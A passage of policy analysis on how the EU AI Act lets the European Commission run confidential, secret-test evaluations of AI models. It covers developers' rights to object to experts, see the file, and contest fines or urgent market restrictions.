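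Under the new rules, the Commission can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also order the developer to turn off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Such an order legally addresses one of the main ways that test questions leak, but the developer's compliance would be as hard to verify as zero data retention.

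Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information they obtain in their work, including trade secrets and source code. It also requires the appointed experts to keep the developer's sensitive information confidential. The article is also meant to protect the effectiveness of inspections and audits, which could support keeping a test secret. But it covers information that officials obtain, and it isn't clear whether this includes questions they write themselves.

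Developers can object to an expert. The Commission has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether the two had a contract in the previous 12 months. A developer can send the Commission its concerns, but the Commission may dismiss an expert because of them only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The rules don't give developers a similar way to object to a test before it takes place.

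If the Commission is considering a fine, it first sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence, and it can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the developer can usually read unredacted documents, sometimes only at the Commission's offices, but they can't pass on what they read. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

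These outside experts could play much the same role as the cleared expert in the hacking dispute, but they might not get to see the test. The right to see the file doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, and the regulation doesn't mention test questions or pass marks. A test written by Commission staff might count as an internal document, while one from an outside contractor might not. The Commission may disclose internal information when necessary to prove a violation, but this exception doesn't give the developer a right to the questions.

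The European Commission doesn't have to commit to a test or pass mark in advance, have a neutral body review the test, or publish the test once it is retired. It runs the evaluation, chooses the experts and decides what the developer can see. The EU's Court of Justice can review and cancel a fine, but only after the Commission has imposed it.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. The developer has no right to see the file until it receives the preliminary findings, so a faulty secret test could delay a release before anyone on the developer's side could examine it. The Commission could reduce this risk by committing to its tests beforehand and letting a cleared expert check the disputed questions within days.
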